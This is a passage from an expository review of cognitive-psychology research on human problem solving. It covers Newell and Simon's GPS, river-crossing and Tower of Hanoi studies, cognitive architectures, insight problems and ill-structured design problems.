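Even a perfect match between GPS and one engineering student would not show how many other problems people solve the same way. Ohlsson points out that Newell and Simon looked for generality in two places. They first looked for a universal strategy, a single way of searching that people apply to every kind of problem, and built GPS to capture it. They later turned to what psychologists now call the *cognitive architecture*, the fixed machinery of memory and basic processes that carries out whatever strategy a person uses. Either idea could be right without the other. People with the same kind of memory might solve a puzzle by quite different methods, just as one computer can run both a chess program and a payroll program.

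By 1970, after detailed tests on only three kinds of task, Simon and Newell regarded means-ends analysis as a special case within a wider family of search methods. A simpler method in the family is *hill climbing*, in which the solver always takes the step that seems to lead nearest to the goal. They compared it to checking whether one is "getting warmer". A hill climber compares the present state with the goal, as GPS does, but sets no subgoals. River-crossing puzzles are a good test of both methods because at one point the solver has to move away from the goal.

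### The trip that takes two people back

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where any missionaries are present. The crossing takes at least eleven trips.

| Trip | Who crosses | People on the far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cannibals go over | 2 |
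| 2 | One cannibal comes back | 1 |
| 3 | Two cannibals go over | 3 |
| 4 | One cannibal comes back | 2 |
| 5 | Two missionaries go over | 4 |
| 6 | One missionary and one cannibal come back | 2 |
| 7 | Two missionaries go over | 4 |
| 8 | One cannibal comes back | 3 |
| 9 | Two cannibals go over | 5 |
| 10 | One cannibal comes back | 4 |
| 11 | Two cannibals go over | 6 |

Someone has to row the boat back after each crossing, so every return trip undoes some progress. One person is enough for most return trips, but trip 6 needs two. After trip 5, each bank has as many missionaries as cannibals. If one missionary rows back, the cannibals outnumber the one left on the far bank. If one or two cannibals row back, they outnumber the missionary on the near bank. Two missionaries could return, but that would only undo trip 5. The solver has to send back one of each, which leaves two people on the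 far bank, the same number as before trip 5.

Someone who judges progress by counting the people on the far bank will dislike this trip. Ohlsson thinks that people begin with some such measure, and that this is why very intelligent people can get stuck on the puzzle for minutes. The puzzle otherwise offers few ways to go wrong. A map of it in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost* (Knowles and Delaney, 2005) shows that only one legal move leads forward from each position, except at the beginning and near the end, where the solver has a choice of correct moves.

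### What people do at the river

GPS could work on this puzzle once a programmer had encoded it, but not in the way people do. According to Ohlsson, Greeno found in 1974 that people build the solution in short runs of correct forward moves. They did not seem to keep a stack of subgoals like the one GPS uses.

Other simulations kept the comparison with the goal but dropped much of the rest of GPS. In *Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task*, Simon and Reed (1976) fitted a simulation to people's performance to explain the effects of a hint and of solving the puzzle a second time. They treated these effects as changes of strategy. One fixed strategy for everybody could not explain why the same person works differently on a second attempt.

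Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977), in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, gave people four versions of the puzzle that differed only in their cover story. The story greatly affected how many illegal moves people tried, but not how many legal moves they needed. Their model combines means-ends rules for choosing moves with assumptions about memory and a process for detecting illegal moves. The simulation sometimes fails to check a move, and sometimes checks it but misses a violation that is hard to see. The model could account for both legal and illegal moves in all four versions.

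Jeffries and colleagues blamed illegal moves mainly on overload, which would fit a thinker with a small short-term memory. Knowles and Delaney's results suggest that carelessness also matters. In their first experiment, 64 students solved the puzzle. As a penalty, some of them had to stop and rate ten words for pleasantness each time they let the travellers be outnumbered, which took about half a minute. These students made fewer illegal moves but about as many legal ones. In a later experiment, the improvement lasted after the penalty ended. The penalty did not reduce the load on memory, so the students must have been able to avoid some of their errors all along.

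Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, tested another part of the Jeffries model, the assumption that solvers consider possible moves in a fixed order. They gave 120 students a larger puzzle, with five missionaries, five cannibals and a boat for three. Two groups of 40 saw a list of the possible moves and the position each would lead to, in a different order for each group. The other 40 saw only the current position. If people normally work through such a list in their heads, seeing it on the screen should help them.

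The three groups averaged 27.9, 27.9 and 27.1 legal moves and took about equally long over each one, so the procedure made no difference. Schmalhofer and Polson concluded that people neither keep a list of moves in mind nor work out where a move will lead before they make it. The result is good evidence that people don't keep a list, but weaker evidence that they don't look ahead, since they might work out the result of a single boat trip so easily that seeing it on a screen saves them no effort. However, the same procedure had helped people with puzzles about measuring water in jugs, so the method can detect a benefit when there is one.

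### A mixture of two strategies

Schmalhofer and Polson then built a model with two strategies that often conflict. The balance strategy keeps equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on each bank, which is an easy way to obey the rule. The means-ends strategy takes as many people over as possible and brings few back. Chance determines which strategy the program follows at a given moment. The program also remembers some positions it has visited and tries not to return to them.

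They tested the model on another 120 students, 40 for each of three puzzles. They also ran it with some of its rules removed, to see what each part contributed. The table gives the average number of legal moves to a solution.

| | Three of each, boat for two | Four of each, boat for three | Five of each, boat for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 16.6 | 18.9 | 28.3 |
| Full model | 17.3 | 18.5 | 27.4 |
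| Without the balance strategy | 18.0 | 15.7 | 32.2 |
| Without the closer checks on a move | 26.0 | 19.2 | 36.8 |
| Without memory for earlier positions | 23.9 | 22.6 | 34.2 |

The middle puzzle is the most demanding test, because Schmalhofer and Polson had set the model's probabilities using data from the other two. Its solution passes through very uneven positions, and without the balance strategy, the program gets through them faster than people do. The students apparently had a habit that made this puzzle harder for them and that a pure means-ends solver would not have.

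Means-ends analysis still has a place in the model. One of the "closer checks" rejects any move that brings a full boat back, and on the smallest puzzle the program wanders far more than people do without these checks. The same check also rejects trip 6, which the solution requires, but the program gets past this point because it makes the closer checks less than half the time.

Schmalhofer and Polson's model was a clear advance on its predecessors. They noted that the earlier simulations had each succeeded on only one river-crossing problem, and that the Jeffries model could handle the five-pair puzzle only with contrived additions. But their own model predicts group averages, which doesn't show that each student mixed the two strategies, because a group in which some people preferred balance and others means-ends might produce similar averages. The students' scores on the four-pair puzzle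 varied more than the model predicted, as one might expect if different students preferred different strategies.

Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, gives the best defence of means-ends analysis. He agrees that people do not use it for everything, but regards it as their main method. In his view, people using it reduce differences and set subgoals, but the structure of a problem can keep one of these from showing. The moves in a river-crossing puzzle do not depend on one another in a way that requires subgoals, so people who are capable of means-ends analysis will look like hill climbers.

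This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute. If hill climbing and working through subgoals both count as means-ends analysis with a part hidden, few ways of solving a puzzle would be evidence against the claim. The balance strategy still would be, because it comes from the rule about outnumbering and not from a difference between the present position and the goal.

### Learning a better strategy

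The Tower of Hanoi does require subgoals, since a disc can't move while a smaller one is on top of it. Anderson quotes a solver who wanted to move disc 4, saw that disc 3 was in the way, and had to move disc 1 before moving disc 3. In another study, Anderson and Kushmerick found that the time people took to make a move was strongly related to the number of subgoals they had to set before it. The evidence for means-ends analysis is therefore much better here than for the river-crossing puzzle, and it includes move times as well as what solvers said.

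People can solve the same puzzle in other ways, however. In lecture notes on cognitive modelling, Goldwater summarises an analysis from 1975 in which Simon identified four classes of strategy:

- breaking the problem down into the problem of moving a smaller tower
- two simpler strategies, in which features of the current position prompt the next move
- learning the sequence of moves by heart

All of these strategies can lead to a solution, but they make different demands on memory, and some carry over to a taller tower better than others. Someone who has memorised the moves for four discs has to start again with five, while someone who knows how to break the problem down can move the top four discs out of the way, move the largest, and put the four back on top of it.

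A solver may also change strategy. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Simon analysed the protocols of one person who attempted the five-disc puzzle four times. At first the learner showed little sign of a strategy and mostly avoided undoing a move or moving the same disc twice in a row. The learner developed new strategies with practice. If means-ends analysis were simply how people approach problems, the learner should have used it from the start.

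Anderson answers that means-ends analysis is innate in humans and other primates, but that people can use it only when they represent the problem suitably. A beginner who doesn't yet see the largest disc as the important one can't set the right subgoals. On this view, the learner acquired a better representation of the puzzle, not a new method. One case can't show whether this is right, because representation and method would usually improve together.

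Research on experts raises a different difficulty. Suppose a car starts from rest and gains 2 metres per second of speed every second. How far does it travel in 5 seconds? A solver can work backward from the distance, which is the average speed multiplied by the time. The first subgoal is then to find the average speed, and the next is to find the final speed, which the average depends on. A solver can also work forward from the given values. The final speed is 10 metres per second, so the average is 5 metres per second and the distance is 25 metres. Both methods use the same arithmetic, but only working backward requires the solver to keep track of subgoals.

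In 1980, Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon reported that novices in physics tended to work backward and experts forward. According to VanLehn, the usual explanation is that experts have met many similar problems. They recognise the type, recall a template for the solution and fill it in, whereas novices search because they have no template.

These findings limit the scope of means-ends analysis more than they refute it. Newell and Simon had offered GPS as a model of people who know no special technique for a problem, whereas physicists know many techniques for problems in their field. But people with years of experience do much of the problem solving that matters in working life. According to VanLehn, by 1988 nobody had modelled experts in subjects like physics as closely as earlier researchers had modelled people solving puzzles. He thought the best theory of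 expert problem solving would be a theory of learning, because what experts do depends heavily on what they know.

### From a general strategy to a general machine

Newell had become impatient with the way psychologists studied the mind. Commenting on a set of symposium papers, Newell (1972) described a question he had planned to ask the speakers. He would pick one of them, work out how many such papers that person had produced each year, and project the total forward to retirement. He would then ask whether psychology would have an adequate science of human beings if it had all those extra papers, each as good as the ones just presented but on new aspects of the problem.

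Newell doubted that separate experiments would add up to a theory without something to unify them. Around the same time, he introduced the first working architecture based on productions, the kind of rule that he and Simon had used to model Subject 3. In such an architecture, the rules vary with the task and the person, while the memories and the process that selects and applies the rules stay the same.

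Newell and Simon made an even broader claim about machinery in their Turing Award lecture. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. Two further properties give the symbols their use:

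- **Designation.** An expression stands for an object if the system can use it to affect the object, or to behave in a way that depends on it.
- **Interpretation.** If an expression stands for a process, the system can carry out that process.

A logic program, for instance, might contain a symbol that designates rule 6. When the program reaches that symbol, it can find the rule and apply it.

Newell and Simon's *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, when analysed, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They compared the hypothesis to the biological doctrine that all living things are made of cells,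 a short statement that guides what researchers look for and leaves the details open.

The physical symbol system hypothesis could still be true even if nobody used means-ends analysis, because a symbol system can run any strategy. Newell and Simon called it an empirical claim that could be false, but it is hard to see what would show that symbol systems are not sufficient for intelligence. If one program fails, someone can always reply that a better organised one would succeed.

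The claim of necessity is easier to test, and large neural networks may provide a test. They run on general-purpose computers, which fit the definition of a symbol system, but their designers do not write out the expressions and processes the networks use to solve problems. Researchers would have to look inside a network for patterns that designate things and for processes that operate on those patterns. If a network turned out to be generally intelligent without them, only the computer running it would be a symbol system, and the hypothesis would explain very little about the network's intelligence.

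### Soar and ACT-R

Soar, the architecture Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, makes problem solving the basis of all higher thinking. According to Newell, adding up a restaurant bill does not feel like solving a problem because a practised person knows which operator to apply at each step and doesn't have to search. When something unexpected comes up, the person starts searching, without switching to a different kind of thinking. Similarly, when Soar's rules do not determine what to do next, it sets up a subgoal to decide, then stores the outcome as a new rule so that it doesn't have to search the next time.

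Anderson's ACT* of 1983, the forerunner of ACT-R, deals with variation in one person's problem solving, which the original theory handled badly. The same person may solve a problem differently on different days, make an occasional slip, or take much longer over a step than before. Anderson and his colleagues recorded such variation in more than 100 students learning to program. A simple production system does the same thing every time its conditions hold, but ACT* gives its rules different strengths, which grow with practice, so it can account for both gradual improvement and variation.

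Both architectures require the user to supply a good deal. *More Simple Problem Solving*, part of Soar's online tutorial, teaches the reader to write a program for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, starting with the operators, state descriptions and goal tests. Newell had to build much the same things for GPS in 1963.

Ernst and Newell concluded that one has to judge a problem solver's generality by how much information it needs about each problem, because a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, would be perfectly general if one ignored the work of programming it. Wright (1985), in *Expertise*, used this point against GPS, arguing that the programmer had done most of the work. The objection applies less strongly to Soar and ACT-R as theories of the mind's machinery, because nobody expects machinery to supply its own problems. But a program's success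 on a puzzle is still partly evidence about the rules its author wrote.

Ohlsson objects that architectures explain little about problem solving in particular. A limit on short-term memory, for example, affects how people read a sentence or do mental arithmetic as well as how they solve problems. The basic processes in an architecture last between about 50 milliseconds and a few tenths of a second, so researchers comparing architectures need precise measurements of very short tasks, in which people already know what to do. Problem solving then disappears from view, he writes, "like an elephant viewed from one inch away".

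His account of where the research went is persuasive, but general mechanisms can explain specific facts about problem solving. Altmann and Trafton (2002) modelled the Tower of Hanoi by treating goals as ordinary memories, with no special store of their own. Old goals linger and interfere with new ones, so the solver needs time to strengthen a new goal and a cue to return to one that is waiting. Altmann and Trafton used these principles to simulate how long people take over their moves and where they make errors. The goal stack in GPS is a perfect record, so it cannot explain why people forget what they were about to do.

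Architectures may also help explain why people change strategy. *The Minimal Control Principle Predicts Strategy Shifts*, a study of an abstract decision task, found that most participants were sensitive to changes in the task's demands, as its principle predicts, although they differed a great deal from one another. Neither study explains how people come up with a strategy, which is what Ohlsson most wants to know. He also admits that there may be no separate theory of problem solving to find. If perception, memory and judgement together explain how people solve problems, then building architectures is the right approach.

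### Whether people could do anything but search

Once means-ends analysis was no longer considered universal, heuristic search remained as the general principle. Newell and Simon presented it in their Turing Award lecture as an empirical finding, but Ohlsson thinks it is necessarily true. He argues that when a problem is unfamiliar, the solver's choices are tentative and some will be wrong. After a bad result, the solver can only try something else or give up. Anyone who succeeds must therefore be able to make a tentative choice, judge the result and vary the next attempt. These are the main components of heuristic search, so by his argument no experiment could show that people solve unfamiliar problems without it.

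The argument is too strong in one respect, because wrong choices are sometimes avoidable. In DONALD + GERALD, a newcomer who reasons carefully can work out the first six letters without guessing. They still have to choose which column to look at next, which can be called a search, but it involves no failed attempts.

It also establishes less than Newell and Simon claimed. A cat that claws at random until it happens to open a box tries things, notices that they have failed and tries others, but their theory was that people search selectively, one step at a time, and largely in their heads. A problem can be unfamiliar without any of this being true, and it may be truer of some tasks than others. De Groot's chess players constantly imagined the results of their moves, whereas the students at the river may have simply sent the boat across to see what happened.

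## Where a person's view of a problem comes from

Before the students could try a move in the river puzzle, they had to understand it in terms of people, banks and boat trips. Newell and Simon's programs started after this step. Newell wrote the description of the puzzle that GPS worked on. The rules for Subject 3 assumed a problem space that the researchers had already worked out from what he said. Critics complained that the theory left out how people come to see a problem in a particular way, and some thought the real thinking happened there.

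### The tennis tournament

Simon and Newell stated the complaint quite fully themselves. They asked how people who first see DONALD + GERALD come to think of it as assigning digits to letters, realise that arithmetic is relevant, or think of starting with the most constrained column. They had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers", and they gave an example in which nearly everything depends on such questions.

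A tennis club is planning a knockout tournament for 109 players. The organisers pair the players, the losers drop out, and the organisers pair the survivors again until one player is left. How should they arrange the pairings to need as few matches as possible?

The problem can be solved by counting losers. Each match eliminates one player, and 108 of the 109 players must be eliminated, so every possible draw takes 108 matches. Adding up the rounds gives the same total (54 + 27 + 14 + 7 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 108). Someone who counts losers doesn't have to search through possible draws, which is the more obvious approach but involves far too many to compare. GPS has no method for switching from comparing draws to counting losers, because its methods all work on whatever objects and operators a programmer has supplied.

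Simon and Newell called this a trick problem and thought that most cases were less extreme. They rejected the claim that the real problem solving is over once a person has a problem space. If that were true, they argued, only the first puzzle of each kind would be a problem, since the solver could reuse the same problem space for the rest. But people who solve one chess problem, letter puzzle or logic exercise do not find the next one trivial.

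Finding the right view of a problem doesn't always make the solution obvious. A chess player with twenty years' experience knows what the pieces do and still has to think about a move. But in the knockout tournament, anyone who sees that each match eliminates one player can say at once that 200 players need 199 matches. How much of the work lies in finding the right view therefore varies from problem to problem, and Simon and Newell built their theory on three tasks that still take plenty of searching once that view is found.

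Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, repeated the argument about the second puzzle but conceded more to the critics. He saw merit in the claim that people put much of their effort into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

### Building a problem space from instructions

VanLehn describes what two people made of the same short puzzle. Three men want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. Large weighs 200 pounds, Medium 120 and Small 80. (Medium and Small cross, one of them comes back, Large crosses, the other brings the boat back, and Medium and Small cross again.)

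A nine-year-old girl solving a river-crossing puzzle, whom VanLehn calls Cathy, checked that she had heard the weight limit correctly, then talked almost entirely about who was sailing where. Her problem space seems to have contained only the positions of the men and the boat, and one operator, sailing across. She evidently assumed that nobody could swim and that the current didn't matter, though the instructions mention neither. A sixty-year-old first took the same puzzle for an arithmetic problem.

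Simon and Newell listed six sources that a person might use to build a problem space:

1. the instructions and any examples that come with them
2. experience with the same task
3. experience with similar tasks, or with parts of this one
4. general methods, such as means-ends analysis
5. general methods for combining instructions with what the person already knows
6. discoveries made while working on the problem

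They had some evidence for the first four, mostly from comparing the problem spaces people used with the information they had been given. For example, a letter puzzle is written as a sum, which suggests that arithmetic will be useful and that a partial solution will look like the same sum with some digits filled in. They included the last two because common sense suggested them. Nobody had yet observed a person forming a problem space.

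People can't always depend on the third source because, according to VanLehn, they rarely notice for themselves that a new problem is analogous to one they have solved before.

Two doctoral students wrote programs that did part of this work. Tom Williams's General Game Playing Program (1965) read the rules of a card or board game, in somewhat simplified English, and combined them with information in its memory about cards, hands, boards and moves. It could then play the game legally, if not well. Donald Williams's Aptitude Test Taker (1969) worked from examples instead of rules. It used solved items from aptitude tests, such as letter series and number analogies, to construct programs for solving more items of the same kind.

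A few years later, J. R. Hayes and Simon wrote a program that read a puzzle in ordinary English and turned it into a description that a program like GPS could use. This automated some of the work Newell had done by hand in 1963.

Simon and Newell noted that the two Williams programs, like the Logic Theorist, demonstrated only sufficiency. A further difficulty with all three is that whoever writes clear instructions has already decided what the objects are and which actions count as moves, so a program that follows the instructions faithfully will reproduce the writer's view of the problem. For the tournament, that would probably mean comparing draws. Such a program can find a way to start, but nothing in particular would make it replace a poor way with a better one.

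People also change their view of a problem by simplifying it while they work. In the logic exercises, subjects often ignored the connectives and concentrated on the letters, much as GPS did when it made a plan. Unlike GPS, they moved freely between full expressions and simplified ones, without seeming to treat them as parts of separate problems. They formed their view of the problem as they searched for a solution, not in a separate stage.

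### The same puzzle with monsters in it

Two puzzles are *isomorphs* if every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other. Isomorphs have solutions of the same length and the same number of possible wrong moves, so if people find one much harder, the reason must be how they represent it or how hard its moves are to think about.

Hayes and Simon wrote isomorphs of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi in which three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) give the rules of two versions in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*.

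| | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn | One globe passes to another monster | One globe changes size |
| Which globe | If a monster holds two globes, only the larger can go | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| Not allowed | Passing a globe to a monster who holds a larger one | Changing a globe to the size of one that a larger monster holds |

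In the Move version, the globes correspond to the discs and the monsters to the pegs. In the Change version, the monsters correspond to the discs and the three globe sizes to the pegs. The sizes are reversed, so the largest monster corresponds to the smallest disc. Both versions have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements, the same number as three discs on three pegs.

People took about twice as long over the Change version as over the Move version. VanLehn reports a much wider gap from experiments that Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon published in 1985. The hardest isomorph took an average of 29.39 minutes, while the easiest, the ordinary puzzle with discs and pegs, took 1.83 minutes. No theory based only on the size and shape of the search can explain this ratio of 16 to 1.

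Changing the story does not always matter so much. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, VanLehn notes, replacing the characters with elves and men had no measurable effect on how long people took or which moves they made. Jeffries and colleagues did find, however, that the story affected how many illegal moves people tried. People can imagine a boat trip just as easily with renamed characters, whereas the monster stories replace lifting a disc with something much less familiar.

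Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to the load on memory. A person can check a move in the ordinary Tower of Hanoi just by looking at the top disc on a peg, but in the Change version they have to imagine a globe at its new size, remember that size and compare it with another monster's globe. People took longer to judge whether a single move was legal when it required them to imagine more things at once.

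The extra time per move was still too small to account for the difference in solution times. People solved these puzzles in two phases, and the difference seems to come from the first, which was longer for the harder puzzles. In that phase they moved slowly, broke rules, and ended up as far from the goal as when they had started. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution, at about the same speed in every version.

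In the final phase, the pauses before people's last five moves typically went long, short, long, short, short, which suggests that they were planning two moves during each long pause. To plan this way, solvers have to hold the rules and a subgoal in mind together. In Kotovsky and Kushmerick's model, a production system of 21 rules, working memory has room for about five items. Until the program has learned a rule of the Change puzzle, that rule takes up four or five of those places, leaving almost no room for a plan.

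This evidence partly supports the critics. These people spent most of their time getting the rules into a usable form, then quickly finished the part that looks like efficient problem solving. But they already knew what the monsters and globes were and what they had to achieve, so learning to use the rules is only part of what the critics meant by framing.

In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) doubted that memory was the main difficulty. They had 26 students solve puzzles either with paper and pencil or by changing pictures on a computer screen. Their results can be compared with those of earlier studies of the Monster Change puzzle.

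| Study | How people worked | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Simon, 1977 | On paper | 29 minutes |
| Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985 | Control group | 14 minutes |
| Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985 | With model monsters and balloons | 19 minutes |
| Lewis and Spoor, 1993 | On paper | 42 minutes |
| Lewis and Spoor, 1993 | On screen, returning to the start after an error | 23 minutes |

Lewis and Spoor argue that people expect objects to keep their size. People can easily picture a disc moving from one peg to another because they have seen things move all their lives, but they have no such experience of globes that change size in a monster's hands. Students who worked on a screen didn't have to picture the change. They could click, see what happened and undo it, and they tried more than twice as many moves as the students who worked on paper. Kotovsky's balloons also showed the current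 position, but people had to work valves to inflate and deflate them, and the balloons gave untrained solvers little help.

That plausibly explains why the story matters, but the experiment doesn't rule out the memory explanation, because a screen that shows the result of a change also means people don't have to remember it. Only six students worked on paper, and the same puzzle took from 14 to 42 minutes across the studies, so the exact ratios are less certain than the general finding.

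### Insight

The monster puzzles are awkward, but a person can solve them in the terms in which they are stated. In an insight problem, the usual way of seeing the problem keeps people from solving it. VanLehn gives the example of attaching a candle to a wall using a few objects, including a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. People miss this because they think of the box as a container, but they have little left to work out once they see it as a possible shelf.

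Insight problems differ from what *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) calls the "move problems" of Newell and Simon, in which the difficulty is spread over many steps. The theory's main evidence comes from people thinking aloud, which is a weakness here because thinking aloud can make insight problems harder to solve.

The Gestalt psychologists said that the solver restructures the problem, but didn't explain how. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) tried to explain it. They start from the *impasse*, a state in which the solver doesn't know what to do next, and propose two ways out. The solver may drop an assumption about what a solution must be like, or break up something they had been seeing as a single unit.

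Sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks illustrate both. Suppose that the solver has to correct each of these by moving one stick:

- **IV = III + III.** Moving the I to the other side of the V gives VI = III + III. This is fairly easy, because the sticks in a numeral like IV look separate.
- **XI = III + III.** The X has to become a V, which means seeing it as two loose sticks. This is breaking up a unit.
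- **III = III + III.** Turning the upright stick of the plus sign on its side gives III = III = III. The solver has to drop the assumption that only the numbers can change.

Knoblich and colleagues used the two mechanisms to predict which problems would be harder and when practice on one kind would help with another, and they tested these predictions in four experiments. This is an advance on the Gestalt account.

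The *nine-dot puzzle* appears to need the first mechanism. The dots form a square of three rows of three, and the solver must cross them all with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. Young, in a popular account of problem solving, uses it to show that the difficulty can lie in finding the problem space that contains the solution. Here is one solution:

1. Draw through the top row from left to right and continue one space beyond it.
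2. Come back diagonally through the right-hand dot of the middle row and the middle dot of the bottom row, ending one space below the left-hand column.
3. Go up the left-hand column to the top.
4. Go diagonally down through the centre to the bottom right-hand corner.

Someone who assumes that the lines must stay inside the square cannot find this solution. Ordinary search also helps to explain why people hold on to the assumption for so long. A solver who stays inside the square can cross three new dots with the first line, two with the second and two with the third. Two dots are then left, and the fourth line can cross only one of them. The first three lines of the correct solution also cross three, two and two, so a solver who judges progress by counting dots gets no hint of being in the wrong problem space until the last line.

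This suggests another view of insight, in which the solver searches among ways of representing the problem much as they would among moves. A useful test case is the *mutilated checkerboard*, a board of 64 squares with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. People who think about where to put the dominoes face an enormous search. But the two missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The dominoes can't cover the board, because each one always covers one square of each colour.

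People might notice colour from their failed attempts, because each time someone places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same colour. Looking for something that stays the same across failed attempts is a heuristic, and it would also work for the tournament, where every draw one tries takes the same number of matches. So a person can search for a better representation without trying representations at random. The weak point is that such a search has no clear boundaries, because nobody can list every way of looking at a checkerboard as a chess program can list the legal moves in a position.

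Simon and Newell maintained that knowledge can build up gradually even when insight feels sudden, so the feeling doesn't settle which view is right. People solving the monster puzzles showed a loosely similar pattern. They slowly got better at using the rules but made no visible progress for most of the session, then quickly reached the goal.

The two views also fit together reasonably well. Ohlsson's mechanisms describe what changes in a representation, and search may explain when a person gives up the old representation and how they find a new one. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* combines them in a model where the representation determines how widely the solver searches. In this puzzle, sixteen sticks form five squares, and the solver must move three sticks to leave four squares of the same size. Four separate squares need all sixteen sticks, so no two squares in the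 answer can share a side.

In a test of the model on 168 people, neither a hint that narrowed the initial search nor a hint meant to change the representation had much effect on its own. This is a problem for any theory in which a single obstacle keeps the solver from the answer. Ohlsson calls the theory of heuristic search "seriously incomplete" until it can explain where problem spaces and strategies come from.

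### Houses, fugues and battleships

In an insight problem it is at least clear what counts as an answer, which is not true of many problems outside the laboratory. Reed (2016) describes *ill-structured problems* as having more than one solution and leaving the solver unsure which concepts, rules and principles are needed. In a 1973 paper, Simon set out to show that programs like GPS could be extended to such problems without any new kind of mechanism.

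Simon argued that well-structured problems are rarer than they seem. Such a problem should have a definite test for a solution, a problem space that includes everything the solver might consider, and a correct description of what each action will do. All of this should take only a practical amount of computation.

Even problems in logic can fail to meet these conditions. A person stuck on a proof may switch to a *truth table*, which checks every combination of true and false, though the original problem didn't include this method. In chess, a program can find the move with the best score and still lose, because the score is only an estimate. Choosing one move may be a well-structured problem, but every reply by the opponent creates a new problem. Simon concluded that the problems people meet in the world are best regarded as ill-structured, and become well-structured only as someone prepares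 them for a solver.

Designing a house is a clearer example, unless the architect uses a standard plan. At the start there is no definite test for a good design, and no one could list all the shapes and materials the architect might consider. Simon's examples include geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. Drawings and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

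Simon took his answer from Walter Reitman, who had analysed what a composer said while writing a fugue. The composer began with little more than the requirement that the piece be a fugue, but each part of it brought new requirements. A fugue needs an exposition, a development and a conclusion. An exposition needs thematic material and something to set against it, and the thematic material needs a motive and a development of that motive.

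A house can break down in the same way, into a floor plan and a structure, then into supports, roofing and utilities, then into plumbing, heating and wiring. Simon proposed that the architect alternates between two processes:

1. A problem solver like GPS works on one small problem, such as the heating.
2. A second process notices something familiar in the design or the drawings and retrieves related information from memory. This might be a goal (keep the house at 70 degrees), a fact about local winters or a choice of fuels.
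3. The new information changes the problem space, and the problem solver continues from there.

At any given moment, the architect therefore has a fairly well-structured problem, although the job as a whole is ill-structured. The scheme suits a small short-term memory, because most of what an architect knows is irrelevant to the task at hand. It also explains some typical failures, such as satisfying a requirement early on, forgetting it, and breaking it later without noticing. An architect who designs the front of the house before the rooms will also end up with a different kind of house than one who starts with the rooms.

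To show that this was realistic, Simon quoted a British official's account from the 1920s of how the navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords first settled the general features they wanted, such as speed and armour. The naval constructors sketched the hull and then called in the engineers, the gunnery experts, the torpedo experts and others in turn, each with a fairly definite problem. When their requirements clashed, they met to agree on compromises. About fourteen departments had a say in the final arrangements.

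The comparison shows that people can design something very complicated by this method. It is weaker evidence of how one architect thinks, because a navy has to divide the work among departments whether or not a single mind would. Simon also had no program that designed houses. He pointed to older programs that had parts of the scheme, such as the NSS chess program, whose move generators responded to features of the position. But he admitted that these programs lacked a large memory they could draw on to keep changing the problem.

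His scheme works best for a designer who already knows the relevant facts and only needs to be reminded of them. It works less well for the checkerboard puzzle. Everyone who tries the puzzle knows and can see that the squares have two colours, but this does not make people think of counting the squares of each colour.

### Who sets the goal

In all the laboratory tasks, the experimenter set the goal and the subject accepted it. An architect's goal comes from more than one person. The client supplies the size of the family and a budget. Simon joked that the architect multiplies this budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The architect supplies most of the rest, and people expect the client to specify less when the architect is more distinguished.

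The goal may also change as the work goes on. The Sea Lords knew roughly what ship they wanted, but they could learn only from the design that their limits ruled out having the best of everything. Deciding what to give up was part of solving the problem. GPS could set new subgoals, but it could not change the expression it was trying to reach.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a successful simulation. Anyone who knows the rules of logic can check a proof, so a program and a student can work toward the same goal. But a composer partly invents the standards for a fugue while writing it, so a program that simulated the composer would have to arrive at similar standards at similar points, as well as produce similar notes.

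Simon's scheme explains reasonably well how one goal leads to others, as when the decision to build a house raises the question of heating, but it does not explain the first goal. He could treat house design as ill-structured only by assuming an architect who wants to be creative and doesn't use the standard plans. Because the scheme doesn't include motives, it can't explain why an architect would choose the harder job.

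## Emotion, competing aims and everyday surroundings

The early simulations did not model mixed motives. An architect who refuses to use a standard plan, for example, may want to impress other architects as well as please the client. GPS works on the problem someone gives it until it succeeds or has nothing left to try, whatever happens around it. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1963 that such differences between the programs and human thinking were fundamental.

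### Neisser's three missing features

Neisser named three features of human thought that he found in no existing or contemplated program:

- It is part of a process of growth and development that continues through life.
- It begins in close association with feelings and never entirely loses that association.
- It nearly always serves several motives at once.

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, quoted these points and agreed that they were true of the programs of the time. Development had a small role in the programs, emotion had almost none, and most programs seemed to pursue a single goal. He left development for another paper and tried to show how a theory of the same kind could include emotion and multiple goals.

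Simon kept the assumption that people do roughly one thing at a time. He argued that if two parts of a mind worked at the same time and depended on each other, something would have to coordinate them, and that coordinator would have to work serially. He therefore needed to explain how a serial thinker could look after many needs.

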